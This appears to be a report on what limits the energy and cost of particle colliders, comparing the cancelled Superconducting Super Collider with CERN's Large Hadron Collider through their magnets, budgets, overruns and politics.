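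The estimate assumes that a new collider must be funded from the field's existing budget. A government that wanted to host the machine could raise the ceiling by adding its own money. Costs also vary by country. Shiltsev (2015), in *Crystal Ball*, notes that China had built synchrotron light sources, a smaller kind of accelerator, for about a third of what comparable ones cost elsewhere. The same saving on a 100 TeV ring would cut its cost to about $10 billion, though Shiltsev warns that the advantage may not last.

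With the more recent budget of about $4 billion a year, the same rule would give about $13 billion, but much of that increase is inflation. Shiltsev's newer assumption of three times the LHC's cost, or $30 billion, is therefore more than an adjustment for inflation. A $30 billion machine would take three-quarters of the world's particle physics budget for a decade, or a third of it for more than 22 years. The $10 billion estimate is roughly what the field could pay from its normal income, while $30 billion would need new money or a much longer construction period.

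### Magnets and the size of a proton ring

The magnets' strength and the ring's size together fix the energy of a proton collider. A proton moving close to the speed of light in a magnetic field $B$ follows a curve of radius $\rho$, and its energy is

$$E\,[\text{TeV}] = 0.3 \times B\,[\text{tesla}] \times \rho\,[\text{km}].$$

The LHC's bending magnets reach 8.3 tesla and bend the beam to a radius of 2.8 km, so the energy per beam is $0.3 \times 8.3 \times 2.8 \approx 7$ TeV. A full circle of that radius would be 17.6 km around. The rest of the 27 km ring holds focusing magnets, accelerating cavities, experiments and other equipment.

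Higher energy requires a stronger magnetic field or a larger ring. Iron magnets reach about 2 tesla. Superconducting magnets made from niobium–titanium, which the LHC uses, reach about 8 tesla, and niobium–tin magnets can reach up to 16. High-temperature superconductors might eventually provide 20 to 40 tesla. Arduini and colleagues report that the LHC's tunnel could hold a 33 TeV collider with 20 tesla magnets. Going from 14 to 100 TeV takes about twice the LHC's field and nearly four times its circumference.

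Magnet technology limits the energy of a ring of a given size. Shiltsev said in 2015 that the 100 TeV ring was not yet feasible, even judged on energy alone, because nobody had fully developed 16 tesla magnets. CERN's 2025 plan for this ring assumes 14 tesla magnets, close to the limit for niobium–tin, and an energy of at least 85 TeV.

A longer ring can make up for a weaker magnetic field. One proposal, the "Collider in the Sea", would place a ring 1,900 km in circumference in the Gulf of Mexico. It would reach 500 TeV with magnets of just 3.2 tesla. Roser and colleagues estimate that it would cost more than $80 billion.

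Designers therefore choose the magnetic field partly by price. Palmer and Gallardo calculated that a collider is cheapest when the costs that grow with length, such as the tunnel, roughly balance those that grow with field. For niobium–titanium at 4 degrees above absolute zero, the cheapest field is about 6 tesla. For a high-temperature superconductor at the same price per kilogram, it is about 12 tesla, and the collider costs almost half as much.

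Such savings depend on the price of the new magnets. Roser and colleagues expect the cost of a metre of mature magnet to rise as the 0.8th power of its field. Doubling the field would halve the length of magnet needed for a given energy, so the magnets would cost about 13% less and the tunnel would be much shorter. But niobium–tin magnets currently cost about twice what this formula gives, and high-temperature superconducting magnets at least twice as much again. At these prices, a stronger field can make the machine more expensive.

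Magnets account for $20 billion of the $30 billion cost of a 100 TeV ring, so making them cheaper would save the most. Cutting their price to a fifth would bring the total down to about $14 billion, while the same cut in tunnelling costs would bring it down only to about $25 billion.

### Radiation in electron rings

Electrons lose so much energy to radiation that a stronger magnet does not help them. The energy an electron loses on each lap rises as $E^4/R$, where $R$ is the radius of the ring. The accelerating cavities must replace this energy. A larger ring reduces the loss but needs a longer tunnel, so the total cost has the form

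$$\text{Cost} = aR + \frac{bE^4}{R},$$

with $a$ and $b$ depending on the price of tunnels and cavities. The cheapest radius is $R = E^2\sqrt{b/a}$, and the cost at that radius is $2\sqrt{ab}\,E^2$. Both the size and the price of the best electron ring therefore rise as the square of its energy. Palmer and Gallardo found that real machines followed this pattern. Scaling up from LEP, which reached about 0.2 TeV in a 27 km ring, they calculated that 0.5 TeV would take a ring 170 km around. By the same rule, 1 TeV would take about 675 km.

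Another, harder limit is the energy at which a particle would lose all its energy in one lap. Shiltsev put this at about 1 TeV for a ring with a 10 km radius, while *Ultimate Limits of Future Colliders* (Bai, Shiltsev and Zimmermann, 2022) gives about 0.5 TeV for the same radius. Both limits rise only as the cube root of the radius, so doubling the energy takes a ring with eight times the radius.

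The effect is already severe at lower energies. Arduini and colleagues describe CERN's proposed electron–positron ring, which would be 91 km around. Its designers have capped the radiation at 50 MW per beam, so the ring can hold far fewer electrons at high energy. Between collision energies of 91 and 365 GeV, the luminosity at each experiment falls a hundredfold.

Protons radiate much less than electrons, but at 50 TeV in a 16-tesla field, a proton would lose roughly 700 times as much energy per lap as in the LHC. This radiation heats magnets that must stay within a few degrees of absolute zero, and removing the heat takes a great deal of electricity. Shiltsev expects radiation to limit the luminosity of proton rings above about 100 to 200 TeV, much as it does in electron rings.

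### Luminosity and electric power

Luminosity must rise as the square of the energy to keep the number of interesting reactions constant. Palmer and Gallardo set a target of $10^{34}$ per square centimetre per second at 1 TeV for electrons, which rises to $10^{36}$ at 10 TeV.

Colliders need more luminosity at higher energies, but limited beam power reduces the luminosity they can deliver. Each particle takes more energy, so for a given beam power the beams hold fewer particles. In *Ultimate Colliders*, Shiltsev shows that luminosity then falls at least in proportion to the rise in energy. A machine with ten times the energy would need a hundred times the original luminosity but could deliver at most a tenth of the original, leaving it short by a factor of at least a thousand.

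More beam power can close part of the gap. In Shiltsev's formula, luminosity is proportional to the beam power squared, divided by the energy, so with everything else equal, a tenfold rise in energy would require about 32 times the beam power. Designers have also raised luminosity without extra power by squeezing beams into smaller spots, but Shiltsev thinks such improvements can offer only limited help at much higher energies.

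Proton colliders have slightly more leeway on the square rule, because a few of their collisions involve pieces of the protons that carry an unusually large share of the energy. Roser and colleagues calculate that a higher-energy proton collider could achieve 70% of the ideal gain in the masses it can search for with much less than the full increase in luminosity. A proton collider that falls short of the square rule could therefore still search for heavier particles than the LHC can, though not as heavy as its energy suggests.

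Collisions also use up the protons in a beam, which might last an hour or only minutes at very high energy and luminosity. Refilling the ring takes time away from experiments. At a luminosity of about $10^{35}$, each crossing of two bunches could produce 1,000 or more collisions at once, which would be hard to tell apart in the detectors. A larger budget would help less with this problem than with tunnels and magnets.

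### Limits that depend on the budget

*Ultimate Colliders* combines these constraints to estimate how far each type of machine could go. Besides his cost limit of three LHCs, Shiltsev assumes that society will accept no more than 3 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, about what a million people use at the world average. For proton rings, he puts the limit at or below 100 TeV. For electron rings, it is about 0.5 TeV. (Muon and plasma machines might do better, but their technology is less mature.)

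The limits of 0.5 TeV for electron rings and 100 TeV for proton rings come from the same assumptions, but physics constrains electron rings much more tightly. At 0.5 TeV, an electron ring is within a factor of two of the energy at which its electrons would radiate away all their energy in one lap. For protons, the corresponding energy is about 250 times the 100 TeV limit, so the assumed budget for construction and electricity limits a proton ring first. Shiltsev estimates that the maximum energy would rise by a factor of 3 to 10 if society would pay for ten LHCs instead of three.

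The limit on electricity is more political than financial. CERN uses about 1.3 terawatt-hours a year. At the €80 per megawatt-hour that Arduini and colleagues assume, 3 terawatt-hours a year would cost €240 million, or €6 billion over 25 years of operation, which is much less than the cost of building the machine. A government might still refuse to supply that much power because of the carbon emissions from generating it or because it is needed elsewhere.

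Bai and colleagues similarly say that conventional colliders have not yet reached their physical limits in energy or luminosity. They attribute the present limits to practical engineering and what society can sustain. These two overlap, because engineers can often solve a problem only at a price that funders will not pay.

Physical laws also help determine how much extra energy a larger budget buys. If the square-root formula holds, doubling the budget for a proton ring buys about four times the energy. For an electron ring, whose cost rises as the square of its energy, it buys only about 40% more.

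## The Superconducting Super Collider, cancelled in 1993

The Superconducting Super Collider (SSC) would have raised the record collision energy from 1.8 TeV to 40 TeV. When Congress cancelled it in October 1993, the US government had backed the project for more than six years. Contractors had dug almost 15 miles of tunnel in Texas, and the project had cost about $2 billion. The SSC offers unusually direct evidence about a cost ceiling because the members of Congress who ended it voted in public and gave their reasons.

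### The design and its purpose

The SSC grew out of a failed project, the ISABELLE collider at Brookhaven. According to *Congress Cancels Funding for the SSC*, a short history from the American Physical Society, magnet problems plagued ISABELLE, which was still unfinished in 1983. That year CERN found the W and Z bosons, which had been ISABELLE's main targets. Leaders of the field decided to abandon ISABELLE and ask for a much bigger collider.

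The Super Collider needed a tunnel 54 miles (87 km) around, about 30 miles south of Dallas. A chain of four smaller accelerators would bring protons to 2 TeV, and the main ring would then accelerate two opposing beams to 20 TeV each. *Super Collider Is Over Budget and Behind Schedule* (1993), a report by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office, lists about 8,300 bending magnets and 1,700 focusing magnets. The bending magnets had a field of 6.6 tesla, weaker than the LHC's 8.3. At that field, a 20 TeV proton follows a curve about 10 km in radius, so the ring had to be very large.

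The Department of Energy's *FY 1992 Congressional Budget Request* says the SSC's purpose was to explore masses in the TeV range. Physicists expected to find the origin of particle masses there, whether that was the Higgs boson or something else, but they did not know how heavy it would be. *Tunnel Visions* (2015), by Riordan, Hoddeson and Kolb, explains that a 40 TeV collider could have found it even if its mass were 2 TeV. Much of the SSC's energy was therefore planned in case the Higgs turned out to be heavy.

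In *Risks and Benefits of Building the Superconducting Super Collider*, a study for the Congressional Budget Office, Webre (1988) compared the masses that the SSC and CERN's planned LHC could explore and what each would cost the United States. The SSC would reach 3–4 TeV for $4.5–5.1 billion, while joining the LHC would give access to 1.0–1.5 TeV for $0.6–1.0 billion. Webre put the effects that physicists were looking for at up to roughly 1 TeV, within range of both machines. However, Webre considered the SSC the less risky design, because the LHC needed magnets of an unusual type and of a strength that nobody had yet achieved.

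### Why the estimate doubled

Officials usually quoted the SSC's cost in "as-spent" dollars, which include expected inflation up to the date of each payment. The table lists the main estimates.

| Date | Estimate | Price basis | What had changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1986 | $3.9–4.2 billion | 1986 dollars | First full design |
| 1987–88 | $4.4 billion | 1988 dollars | Estimate presented to Congress |
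| 1987–88 | $5.3 billion | As spent | The same estimate with future inflation |
| 1989 | $5.9 billion | As spent | Slower funding at the start |
| January 1990 | $7.2 billion | As spent | Redesign, more realistic labour costs |
| January 1991 | $8.25 billion | As spent | Official baseline after several reviews |
| May 1993 | Over $11 billion | As spent | Omitted costs added, three-year delay |

Real cost growth accounted for about $2 billion of the rise to $8.25 billion, and inflation for the remaining $0.9 billion or so. The 1991 baseline included $1.28 billion for future inflation. Without it, the estimate was about $7 billion in 1990 dollars, or roughly $6.4 billion in 1988 dollars, since prices rose by about 8% between those years. This was a real increase of 46% in three years.

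Congress had been warned of an overrun of almost exactly this size. Webre found that the department's four previous accelerators of the 1980s had overrun by an average of 46% in real terms, and calculated that the SSC would cost $6.4 billion in 1988 dollars if it did the same. The close match is partly luck, because two of the four had overrun by 64% and 122% and the other two hardly at all. According to *Trying Times*, a January 1990 report in Physics Today, the energy secretary at the time disregarded the study.

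The redesign is the best-known part of the cost increase. The original magnets had a beam opening, or aperture, 4 cm across. Filling the ring would take half an hour, during which protons had to survive ten million laps. The magnets' fields are less accurate away from the centre of the opening, so protons that wander too far can hit the wall. In 1990 the laboratory widened the aperture to 5 cm, which required more superconducting cable. Roy Schwitters, the SSC's director, says in an American Institute of Physics interview (*Roy Schwitters*) that simulations had convinced him the change was necessary.

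The wider aperture accounted for only a small part of the SSC's cost increase, according to figures from the time. *Physics Today* put it at $300 million, alongside $288 million for a more powerful feeder accelerator and $230 million for bypass tunnels around the detectors. The aperture's share was less than a quarter of the $1.3 billion increase between 1989 and January 1990, and about 5% of the total rise from $5.3 billion to $11 billion. Schwitters later told the Houston television station KHOU that the change had cost $1 billion, which would still be less than a fifth of the total rise. *The Quest for Understanding* (2024), which proposes reviving the SSC with newer magnets, nevertheless gives the aperture change as the main reason for the higher cost.

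The early price was probably too low for a working machine. Maury Tigner, who led the original design group, called the 40 mm aperture "aggressive" and said the group had chosen it to save money. *Manufacturing and Testing of Accelerator Superconducting Magnets* (2015) lists apertures of 56 to 80 mm for completed superconducting colliders. Schwitters also told KHOU that the designers had left out important parts because they expected to build at Fermilab, which already had them. He thought this "lowballing" might have been a fatal flaw.

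Two additions account for the estimate's rise from $8.25 billion to $11 billion, without any overspending or further redesign. Rezendes (1993), in *Superconducting Super Collider's Total Estimated Cost Will Exceed $11 Billion*, testified for the General Accounting Office that the Department of Energy had left $1.2 billion out of its baseline, including $543 million for detectors. The department replied that it had always reported accelerator costs this way. The other addition was at least $1.6 billion for President Clinton's plan to spend less each year and finish three years later, which meant more years of salaries, overheads and inflation.

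The auditors found that the construction subcontractor was running 51% over budget, which would mean an overrun of $630 million by completion. The contractor, a non-profit group of universities called Universities Research Association (URA), took on the project in January 1989 but did not produce a monthly cost report from the required control system until December 1992. Its accounts showed a net saving of $2.1 million, but complete records would have shown a deficit of $19.9 million. URA also had documents listing $2 billion in possible further cost increases, of which officials considered $600 million likely.

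The department's own review was milder. *DOE Committee Reviews SSC Cost and Schedule* (AIP, 1993) reports that a committee of 75 people spent three weeks on it in July 1993. They agreed that the completed fifth of the project was worth what it had cost, but warned that the total could reach $9.95 billion even without Clinton's delay. Adding the delay brings this to about $12 billion. Poor control therefore explains only a small part of the $11 billion estimate, but it did more damage by leaving nobody able to tell Congress the final cost.

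### Texas, foreign partners and the end of the Cold War

President Reagan approved the SSC in 1987, before a site was chosen. Twenty-six states competed for it, according to *Super Boondoggle* (Jeffreys, 1992), a paper for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Two days after the 1988 election, the energy secretary announced that Texas had won, according to Mervis in *Big Collisions Are In Store For The SSC*. Jeffreys quotes *Congressional Quarterly* as saying that support in Congress had been nearly unanimous until then, but that members increasingly saw the SSC as a costly project for the benefit of Texas. Texas itself pledged up to $1 billion.

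The department also planned to raise $1.7 billion abroad, including $1.36 billion from Japan. By the end of the 1992 fiscal year it had received $15 million, according to AIP. Western European countries had the LHC to pay for, and talks with South Korea stalled because the department would not guarantee Korean companies a chance to bid for the magnets. In January 1993 the department told Congress that it was confident of only $400 million in foreign money, which left a gap of $1.3 billion.

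American officials had made it hard for other countries to join as partners. In *Some remarks concerning the Cost/Benefit Analysis applied to LHC at CERN* (2015), Herwig Schopper, a former head of CERN, recalls a meeting in Washington where European and Japanese representatives asked whether they could still discuss the machine's design. The leader of the US delegation replied that the president had decided to build it, and "you join or leave it", which ended the negotiations.

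The department was also promoting the SSC at home as a symbol of American leadership in science. This argument did little to attract foreign partners, and it lost much of its force in Washington when the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991. *Big Science and the Large Hadron Collider* (2011) argues that the end of the Cold War removed national prestige as a motive for large scientific projects. Riordan's *The Demise of the Superconducting Super Collider* (2000) also emphasises the end of the Cold War, linking it to pressure to cut budget deficits and to new priorities in science policy.

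### The case against the machine

Most opponents in Congress accepted that the science was good. Sherwood Boehlert, a Republican who helped lead the campaign against the SSC, told the House, "It simply is not affordable science." AIP's *Selections from House Debate on Superconducting Super Collider Funding* (1993) records that Fred Upton called the collider "a want, not a need" in a June 1993 debate. Jim Slattery, who led the opposition for the Democrats, said a $300 billion deficit gave Congress no choice.

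Other opponents objected to how much one field would receive. Webre had calculated in 1988 that construction would cost about $600 million a year for five years, equal to 7% of all federal spending on basic research and 13% of the portion for physical sciences. The country's 2,200 particle physicists made up about 3% of its active basic researchers and already received 6.6% of the money. Philip Anderson, a Nobel laureate who studied condensed matter, complained that the results of particle physics were almost completely irrelevant to the rest of science. Boehlert pointed out that federal agencies were turning down more than two-thirds of scientists' grant applications.

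Supporters answered that the SSC's budget was small compared with other research budgets. Robert Livingston noted that the National Institutes of Health received $10–11 billion a year, about as much as the SSC's entire construction would cost. Particle physicists did have reason to fear losing money to the SSC, however. In 1991 an advisory panel considered how the field would cope with a 10% budget cut. Physics Today's *Victim of House Budget Balancing War, SSC Now Faces Uncertain Fate* (1992) reports that the panel still ranked the SSC first, even though the other major laboratories would probably lose 9–13% of their operating budgets. Cancelling the SSC brought no increase in funding for researchers in other areas of physics, according to APS.

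Jeffreys argued that the project rested on unproven technology and that any useful spin-offs would be cheaper to develop directly. The collider needed more than 8,600 bending magnets, and only 11 prototypes existed in 1992. Jeffreys also suggested that much cheaper linear electron–positron colliders might soon compete with the SSC, but no laboratory has built one in the more than three decades since.

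### The votes of 1992 and 1993

In 1991 the House rejected an attempt to cancel the SSC by 251 votes to 165. A year later, the House fell nine votes short of passing a constitutional amendment requiring a balanced budget. The next spending bill included money for the SSC, and on 17 June 1992 the House voted 232 to 181 to stop that funding. Days earlier, the collider's opponents had counted fewer than 200 votes for their side. Leon Panetta, who chaired the House Budget Committee and voted against the collider, said that members wanted to show they could tackle the deficit without an amendment. The Senate kept the project going.

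The audits of early 1993 gave opponents new material. On 24 June the House voted against the SSC again, by 280 to 150. At a hearing six days later, John Dingell called the SSC one of the worst cases of contract mismanagement his committee had seen. The energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary, then decided to replace URA as construction manager.

The Senate again supported the SSC, so negotiators from the two chambers had to settle its funding. AIP's *Looking Back* (1993) reports that the collider's supporters kept its critics out of these talks and restored the full $640 million for the coming year. This may have ended any chance of a compromise, because House members resented a small group overruling their vote. On 19 October the House voted 282 to 143 to send the bill back with instructions to end the project, as AIP's *Back to the Precipice* (1993) reported the next day.

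Two days later the negotiators gave in and redirected the $640 million to closing down the project. Clinton signed the bill on 29 October and called the termination "a serious loss" to science, according to Deseret News' *Clinton reluctantly kills super collider project* (1993). GAO's *Additional Funds for Terminating the Super Collider Are Not Justified* (1994) gives an estimate of $568 million for closing the site, not counting the $539 million refund that Texas was demanding.

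New members of Congress were especially hostile to the SSC, and 81 of the 113 who took part in the key House vote opposed it. Many had campaigned on cutting government spending. But the collider would still have lost without the new members' votes, by roughly 200 to 115.

### Competing explanations

The SSC was not cancelled because of technical failure. The Department of Energy's reviewers were satisfied with its progress, and the LHC, also a proton collider, has since operated with magnets that are stronger and have a wider aperture than the SSC's. Most of the difficult construction still lay ahead in 1993, including mass production of the magnets, so further delays were likely. But none of the project's main opponents in Congress argued that the machine could not be built.

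The voting record also suggests that the rising price was not the only reason for the cancellation. Support for the SSC among voting House members fell from 60% in 1991 to 44% in June 1992, while the official estimate stayed at $8.25 billion. It fell further, to 35%, by June 1993, after an election, the audits and the $11 billion figure. Some critics doubted the $8.25 billion estimate, however, and the department's own independent cost estimators had already put the total at $9.3 billion, or $11.8 billion with related spending.

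Thomas Kirk, deputy director of the SSC laboratory during its closure, made a similar point at a 2001 meeting of the American Physical Society. "This number, in my judgment, was not what killed the SSC," he said of the $11 billion estimate, according to Raddick's report on the session for APS News. Other large physics projects had doubled in cost during design and still received the money to finish. David Goldston, a congressional aide who had worked for Boehlert, thought the increases mattered because they made the project look out of control. The same Congress kept funding the space station, which had similar problems but supported more jobs in more places.

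Kirk blamed the managers. The person in charge of designing the superconducting magnets had no experience with magnets or very low temperatures, and the project's three leaders in Texas rarely spoke to one another. Riordan and colleagues trace such problems to the SSC's size. The project needed a new laboratory with a new staff, and physicists clashed with engineers from the defence industry. A reviewer of their book, writing in Physics Today's *Tunnel Visions*, had managed construction of a smaller superconducting accelerator in Virginia, where parts of the same management model worked well. That success supports the view that scale was the difficulty, though one project is limited evidence.

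Riordan and colleagues conclude that a 20 TeV collider, or a smaller extension of Fermilab, would probably have survived the budget cuts and found the Higgs boson. One option in 1983 was to build a 4–5 TeV machine at Fermilab for about $600 million. *FCC-ee* (2019), a defence of CERN's plans for its next collider, likewise suggests that history might have been different if the SSC could have used an existing tunnel at a site such as Fermilab.

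By Shiltsev's formula, a collider with half the SSC's energy, tunnel length and power would have cost only 29% less on a new site. Using existing feeder accelerators could have saved up to another third, so much of the benefit would have come from building at Fermilab. But Riordan and colleagues acknowledge that the department could not simply have given Fermilab a project of several billion dollars. They think only an upgrade costing less than $1 billion could have avoided a contest between states. The 4–5 TeV machine would have met that limit, but in 1983 nobody knew that the Higgs was light enough for a collider of that size to have a good chance of finding it.

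The argument for a smaller machine is partly about cost, because it assumes that Congress would have paid for something cheaper. In October 1993 about $9 billion of the $11 billion remained to be spent, and the House refused to commit it. The country could have afforded the machine, since the $640 million for the coming year was about 0.2% of the deficit that Slattery cited. The ceiling depended on what the machine was worth to members who mostly came from other states, had no foreign partners to share the bill, and wanted to show voters that they could cut spending.

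The ceiling seems to have applied to each year's spending as much as to the total. The department calculated that it needed $1.2 billion in 1994 to keep the project close to its schedule. Clinton, who supported the SSC, asked for $640 million and planned $551–591 million a year for 1995 to 1997. At the auditors' request, the SSC laboratory had calculated that it could never finish on a steady $550 million a year in federal money, because overheads and inflation would consume most of the funds after 2000. An official replied that managers could reorganise the work to suit a smaller budget, but only up to a point. Clinton's plan assumed larger sums from 1998, which a future Congress would have to approve.

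## The Large Hadron Collider and why it was finished

While the US was starting and then cancelling the SSC in Texas, CERN was planning a smaller proton collider, the LHC, with a design energy of 14 TeV, about a third of the SSC's. When CERN settled the final plan in 1996, it put the price at 2.6 billion Swiss francs, or $1.9 billion. Much of the gap between this and the SSC's $11 billion comes from different accounting conventions. By Shiltsev's figures, which use US accounting for both machines, the LHC still cost only a third to a half as much as the SSC.

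### A proton ring in an electron collider's tunnel

According to CERN's *The Large Hadron Collider* (1994), planners recognised in 1977, before LEP was built, that its tunnel would make more economic sense if a later machine could use it too. In the interview *The LHC Timeline* (Maiani and Bonolis, 2017), Luciano Maiani, who became head of CERN in 1999, describes a dispute over the tunnel's width. Britain and other northern countries wanted it as narrow as possible so that its cost would not endanger LEP, while others wanted room for superconducting magnets. They compromised on a tunnel wide enough for one proton ring but not two.

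A proton collider normally needs two rings because its beams travel in opposite directions and need opposite magnetic fields to bend them inwards. Electrons and positrons can share a ring because they have opposite charges. In 1985 Giorgio Brianti of CERN presented a "two-in-one" magnet, which holds both beam pipes in a single structure and gives each pipe its own field direction. Outside experts who reviewed the project in 1993 considered this design the cheapest way to reach the planned performance.

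Since the tunnel fixed the ring's radius, the collider's energy depended on the strength of its magnets. CERN planned 1,232 bending magnets, cooled with liquid helium to 1.9 degrees above absolute zero, with a field of about 8.4 tesla, stronger than in any previous accelerator. The SSC's designers had planned 6.6-tesla magnets in a ring three times as long. Physics Today's *CERN Council Decides to Build LHC Now—and Pay for It Later* (1997) reports that the magnets made up nearly half of the LHC's cost. CERN also used four existing accelerators to feed the ring and reused some of LEP's cooling equipment and cabling.

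Carlo Rubbia, who ran CERN from 1989 to 1993, argued that high luminosity could partly make up for the LHC's lower energy, because more collisions would include more of the rare, unusually energetic ones. In *The LHC Timeline*, Maiani recalls that a luminosity about a hundred times the usual level would let the LHC find particles of up to 2.5–3 TeV, compared with about 5 TeV for the SSC. Maiani was not entirely convinced. The SSC's operators could have raised its luminosity later, while CERN could not easily have raised the LHC's energy.

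### Paying from a constant budget

CERN's member states pay for the laboratory as a whole. Under the *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), each country's share depends on its national income, and the CERN Council, where every member has one vote, revises the shares every three years. For 2026, CERN lists contributions of 1.23 billion francs from 25 members, including 20% from Germany, 15% from Britain and 13% from France.

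The treaty sets a rule for the shares but does not fix the total. The Council votes on a budget every year, and a country can leave at the end of the financial year after the one in which it gives notice. However, one country cannot easily stop a single project. CERN's *Approval of the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) Project*, the draft of the 1994 decision, places the LHC in the laboratory's "basic programme", which the Council had treated as a single package since 1978. A member could not easily stay in CERN and refuse to pay for the LHC, and changing the programme required the votes of two-thirds of all members.

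The Council declared the LHC the right next machine in December 1991 but took three more years to agree on the money. CERN calculated in 1994 that existing budgets would cover all but 500 million francs of the cost if the machine started in 2002. Germany and Britain withheld their approval that June, partly over whether France and Switzerland should pay extra as hosts, according to Hansard (1994), the British parliamentary record. The cancellation of the SSC had left the LHC without a rival, but it also encouraged doubters. Maiani recalls several countries asking why they should spend the money if the Americans had given up.

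In December 1994 the Council approved a machine that CERN could build without new money. CERN (1994) announced that the first stage would reach 10 TeV in 2004 and that additional magnets would bring the machine to 14 TeV by 2008. The first stage would have only two-thirds of the magnets, and Maiani says many people doubted that such a machine could work, because its cooling system was complicated. Members froze their contributions for three years and planned to raise them by 1% a year after that, assuming 2% inflation. If other countries offered enough money by 1997, the Council could go straight to 14 TeV.

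Llewellyn Smith, then CERN's director-general, spent the next two years finding the money. CERN (1996) lists 8.85 billion yen from Japan, 134 million francs from Russia, 30 million Canadian dollars from Canada and $12.5 million from India. The United States offered $530 million, about $200 million for the accelerator and the rest for detectors. An American advisory panel had noticed that the government's spending plans for particle physics still included an increase left over from the SSC, and recommended using it for the LHC. Martha Krebs, a US energy official, told Physics Today that the world would build "only one new accelerator at a time".

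In August 1996 Germany, which was still paying for reunification, asked to contribute less and threatened to leave CERN and rejoin on different terms. The other members would not give Germany its own discount, so in December 1996 the Council reduced everyone's contributions, by 7.5% in 1997 and by 9.3% from 2001, compared with the 1994 plan. Maiani estimated that this cost CERN 600–700 million francs over the construction period. At the same meeting, the Council approved the full 14 TeV machine for 2005. The approved plan had no contingency. It protected the LHC's funding from the cut and allowed CERN to spread the payments until 2008, so the rest of the laboratory had to absorb the loss. CERN cut salaries by 2.5% in exchange for extra leave, and planned to shrink its staff by 30% over ten years.

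### The overrun of 2001

The first sign of trouble came in 1999, when CERN asked companies to bid for an initial batch of magnets and the offers were about twice the planned cost. Lyn Evans, who led the construction, thought the companies were charging for risks they did not yet understand, so CERN rejected the bids and built more prototypes. The bids for the full set in 2001 were much lower but still about 30% above the plan, and this time CERN had to accept them.

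Maiani then asked every group what it needed to finish. In September 2001 he told the member states that the LHC would cost another 850 million francs. Physics Today's *CERN Grapples with LHC Cost Hike* (2001) attributes 180 million of this to magnet assembly, 150 million to unplanned prototypes, 150 million to outside contractors and 120 million to computing. A further 70 million went to digging the cavern for the CMS detector, where an underground river had forced engineers to freeze the ground with liquid nitrogen.

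Only 480 million francs of the increase was for items in the original LHC budget, an overrun of about 18%. CERN had expected to pay for the rest from its general budget, but the 1996 cut had removed the slack. Maiani also describes a habit of "planning for success", in which managers wrote down 80 when a group said it needed 100 and left the group to find the difference. An external review committee found the technology sound but, according to CERN Courier's *Committee affirms LHC as global priority* (2002), criticised "serious weaknesses" in cost control, contract management and financial reporting. Auditors had made similar criticisms of the SSC.

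The Dutch delegate asked Maiani to resign, and members responded coolly to a proposed 4% rise in contributions. CERN instead absorbed most of the overrun. Physics Today's *Recipe for LHC Success* (2002) reports that CERN moved the start from 2005 to 2007, extended the payments to 2010 and cut other research. It planned to shut two older accelerators for all of 2005 and moved their engineers to the LHC. It also borrowed €300 million from the European Investment Bank (CERN, 2002). The Council had foreseen a loan when it approved the LHC in 1996.

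Delay helped CERN because its members contributed about a billion francs each year, some of which could go to the LHC, and the laboratory would have employed many of the same people anyway. The SSC's laboratory existed to build one machine, so delay only added to the project's cost.

Other physicists bore much of the burden of CERN's solution. Friedrich Dydak, who was planning a neutrino facility at CERN, said only half of the particle physics community wanted to work on the LHC. The theorist Alvaro De Rújula warned that cutting both research and development "may be suicidal".

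CERN had already favored the LHC over LEP in the 1990s. Maiani says the manufacturer of LEP's superconducting cavities offered an extra batch that could have raised the collider's energy by about 30 GeV, but Llewellyn Smith declined because he had no money for it. The extra energy would have been more than enough to produce the Higgs boson. The price Maiani gives, 15 million francs, seems low, since electrons would have lost about 70% more energy per lap with LEP running at 239 GeV than at 209 GeV.

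### What the published costs include

CERN's figures for the LHC range from 2.2 to 6.5 billion francs. The lowest, from CERN (1993), covers materials, equipment and extra civil engineering for the machine alone. The highest, from a later CERN breakdown, also includes staff and CERN's share of the detectors and computing, but excludes what other institutes spent on the detectors.

The largest widely quoted figure is *Forbes*'s $13.25 billion for finding the Higgs boson, which has since appeared in forecasts of AI spending. According to IBTimes' report of the *Forbes* figure, it includes $4.75 billion for construction and $5 billion for experiments. The remaining $3.5 billion presumably covers running costs, which the article puts at about $1 billion a year from 2008. The total is therefore a poor guide to the price of building a collider, and it attributes almost everything the LHC had cost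 by 2012 to one discovery.

| Published cost | Source | What it covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.2 billion francs | CERN | Planned machine, materials only, 1993 prices |
| 3.8 billion francs | CERN | Machine and experimental areas, materials only, including research, feeder accelerators and tests |
| 5.0 billion francs | CERN | The same with CERN's staff |
| 6.5 billion francs | CERN | The same with CERN's share of detectors and computing |
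| Nearly $10 billion | Riordan and colleagues | Construction with labour and equipment from partner countries |
| $13.25 billion | IBTimes | Construction, experiments and running costs up to the Higgs discovery |

CERN's figure of 5.0 billion francs is its most useful one for comparison with other machines, because it includes staff costs and excludes the detectors. It also excludes the original tunnel, so it understates what the same collider would cost on an empty site.

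### The LHC and the SSC compared

| | SSC | LHC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Design collision energy | 40 TeV | 14 TeV |
| Main tunnel | 87 km, new | 27 km, already built for LEP |
| Feeder accelerators | Four new | Four existing |
| Laboratory | New | Existing |
| Main funding | Annual votes in Congress | Shared contributions under a treaty |
| Price increase at the crisis | $8.25 billion to over $11 billion | 2.6 to 3.45 billion francs |
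| Response | Cancellation | Delay, borrowing and cuts elsewhere |

The LHC survived even though its official price rose about as much as that of the Superconducting Super Collider. Both prices had risen by about a third when the projects reached their crises, partly because managers had left items out of the budgets. Riordan and colleagues put the LHC's eventual overrun at more than 40%.

Riordan and colleagues give more weight to how CERN is run. Its Council is made up of representatives of science ministries, who usually decide by consensus, and no parliamentary committee could summon the director to testify about the overrun. Scientists in other fields could object through their ministries before the Council approved the project, whereas in the United States they had to make their case in newspapers and congressional hearings. They also credit Evans, who had decades of experience with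 proton colliders and led an established team.

The cost to each government was also much lower than for the SSC. Spread over 1997 to 2008, the planned 2.6 billion francs comes to about 220 million a year. Germany, the largest contributor, was paying 22.5% of CERN's budget, so its share of the LHC would have been about 50 million francs a year, or $36 million. Staff and detectors would add to this, but the United States was due to spend $640 million on the SSC in 1994 alone.

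Treaty funding does not remove political pressure, as Germany's demands in 1996 show. But under the treaty, Germany could reduce its payments only by persuading the other members to cut CERN's whole budget, or by leaving CERN and losing its place in every project. The House of Representatives, by contrast, could vote against the SSC without cutting the rest of American particle physics.

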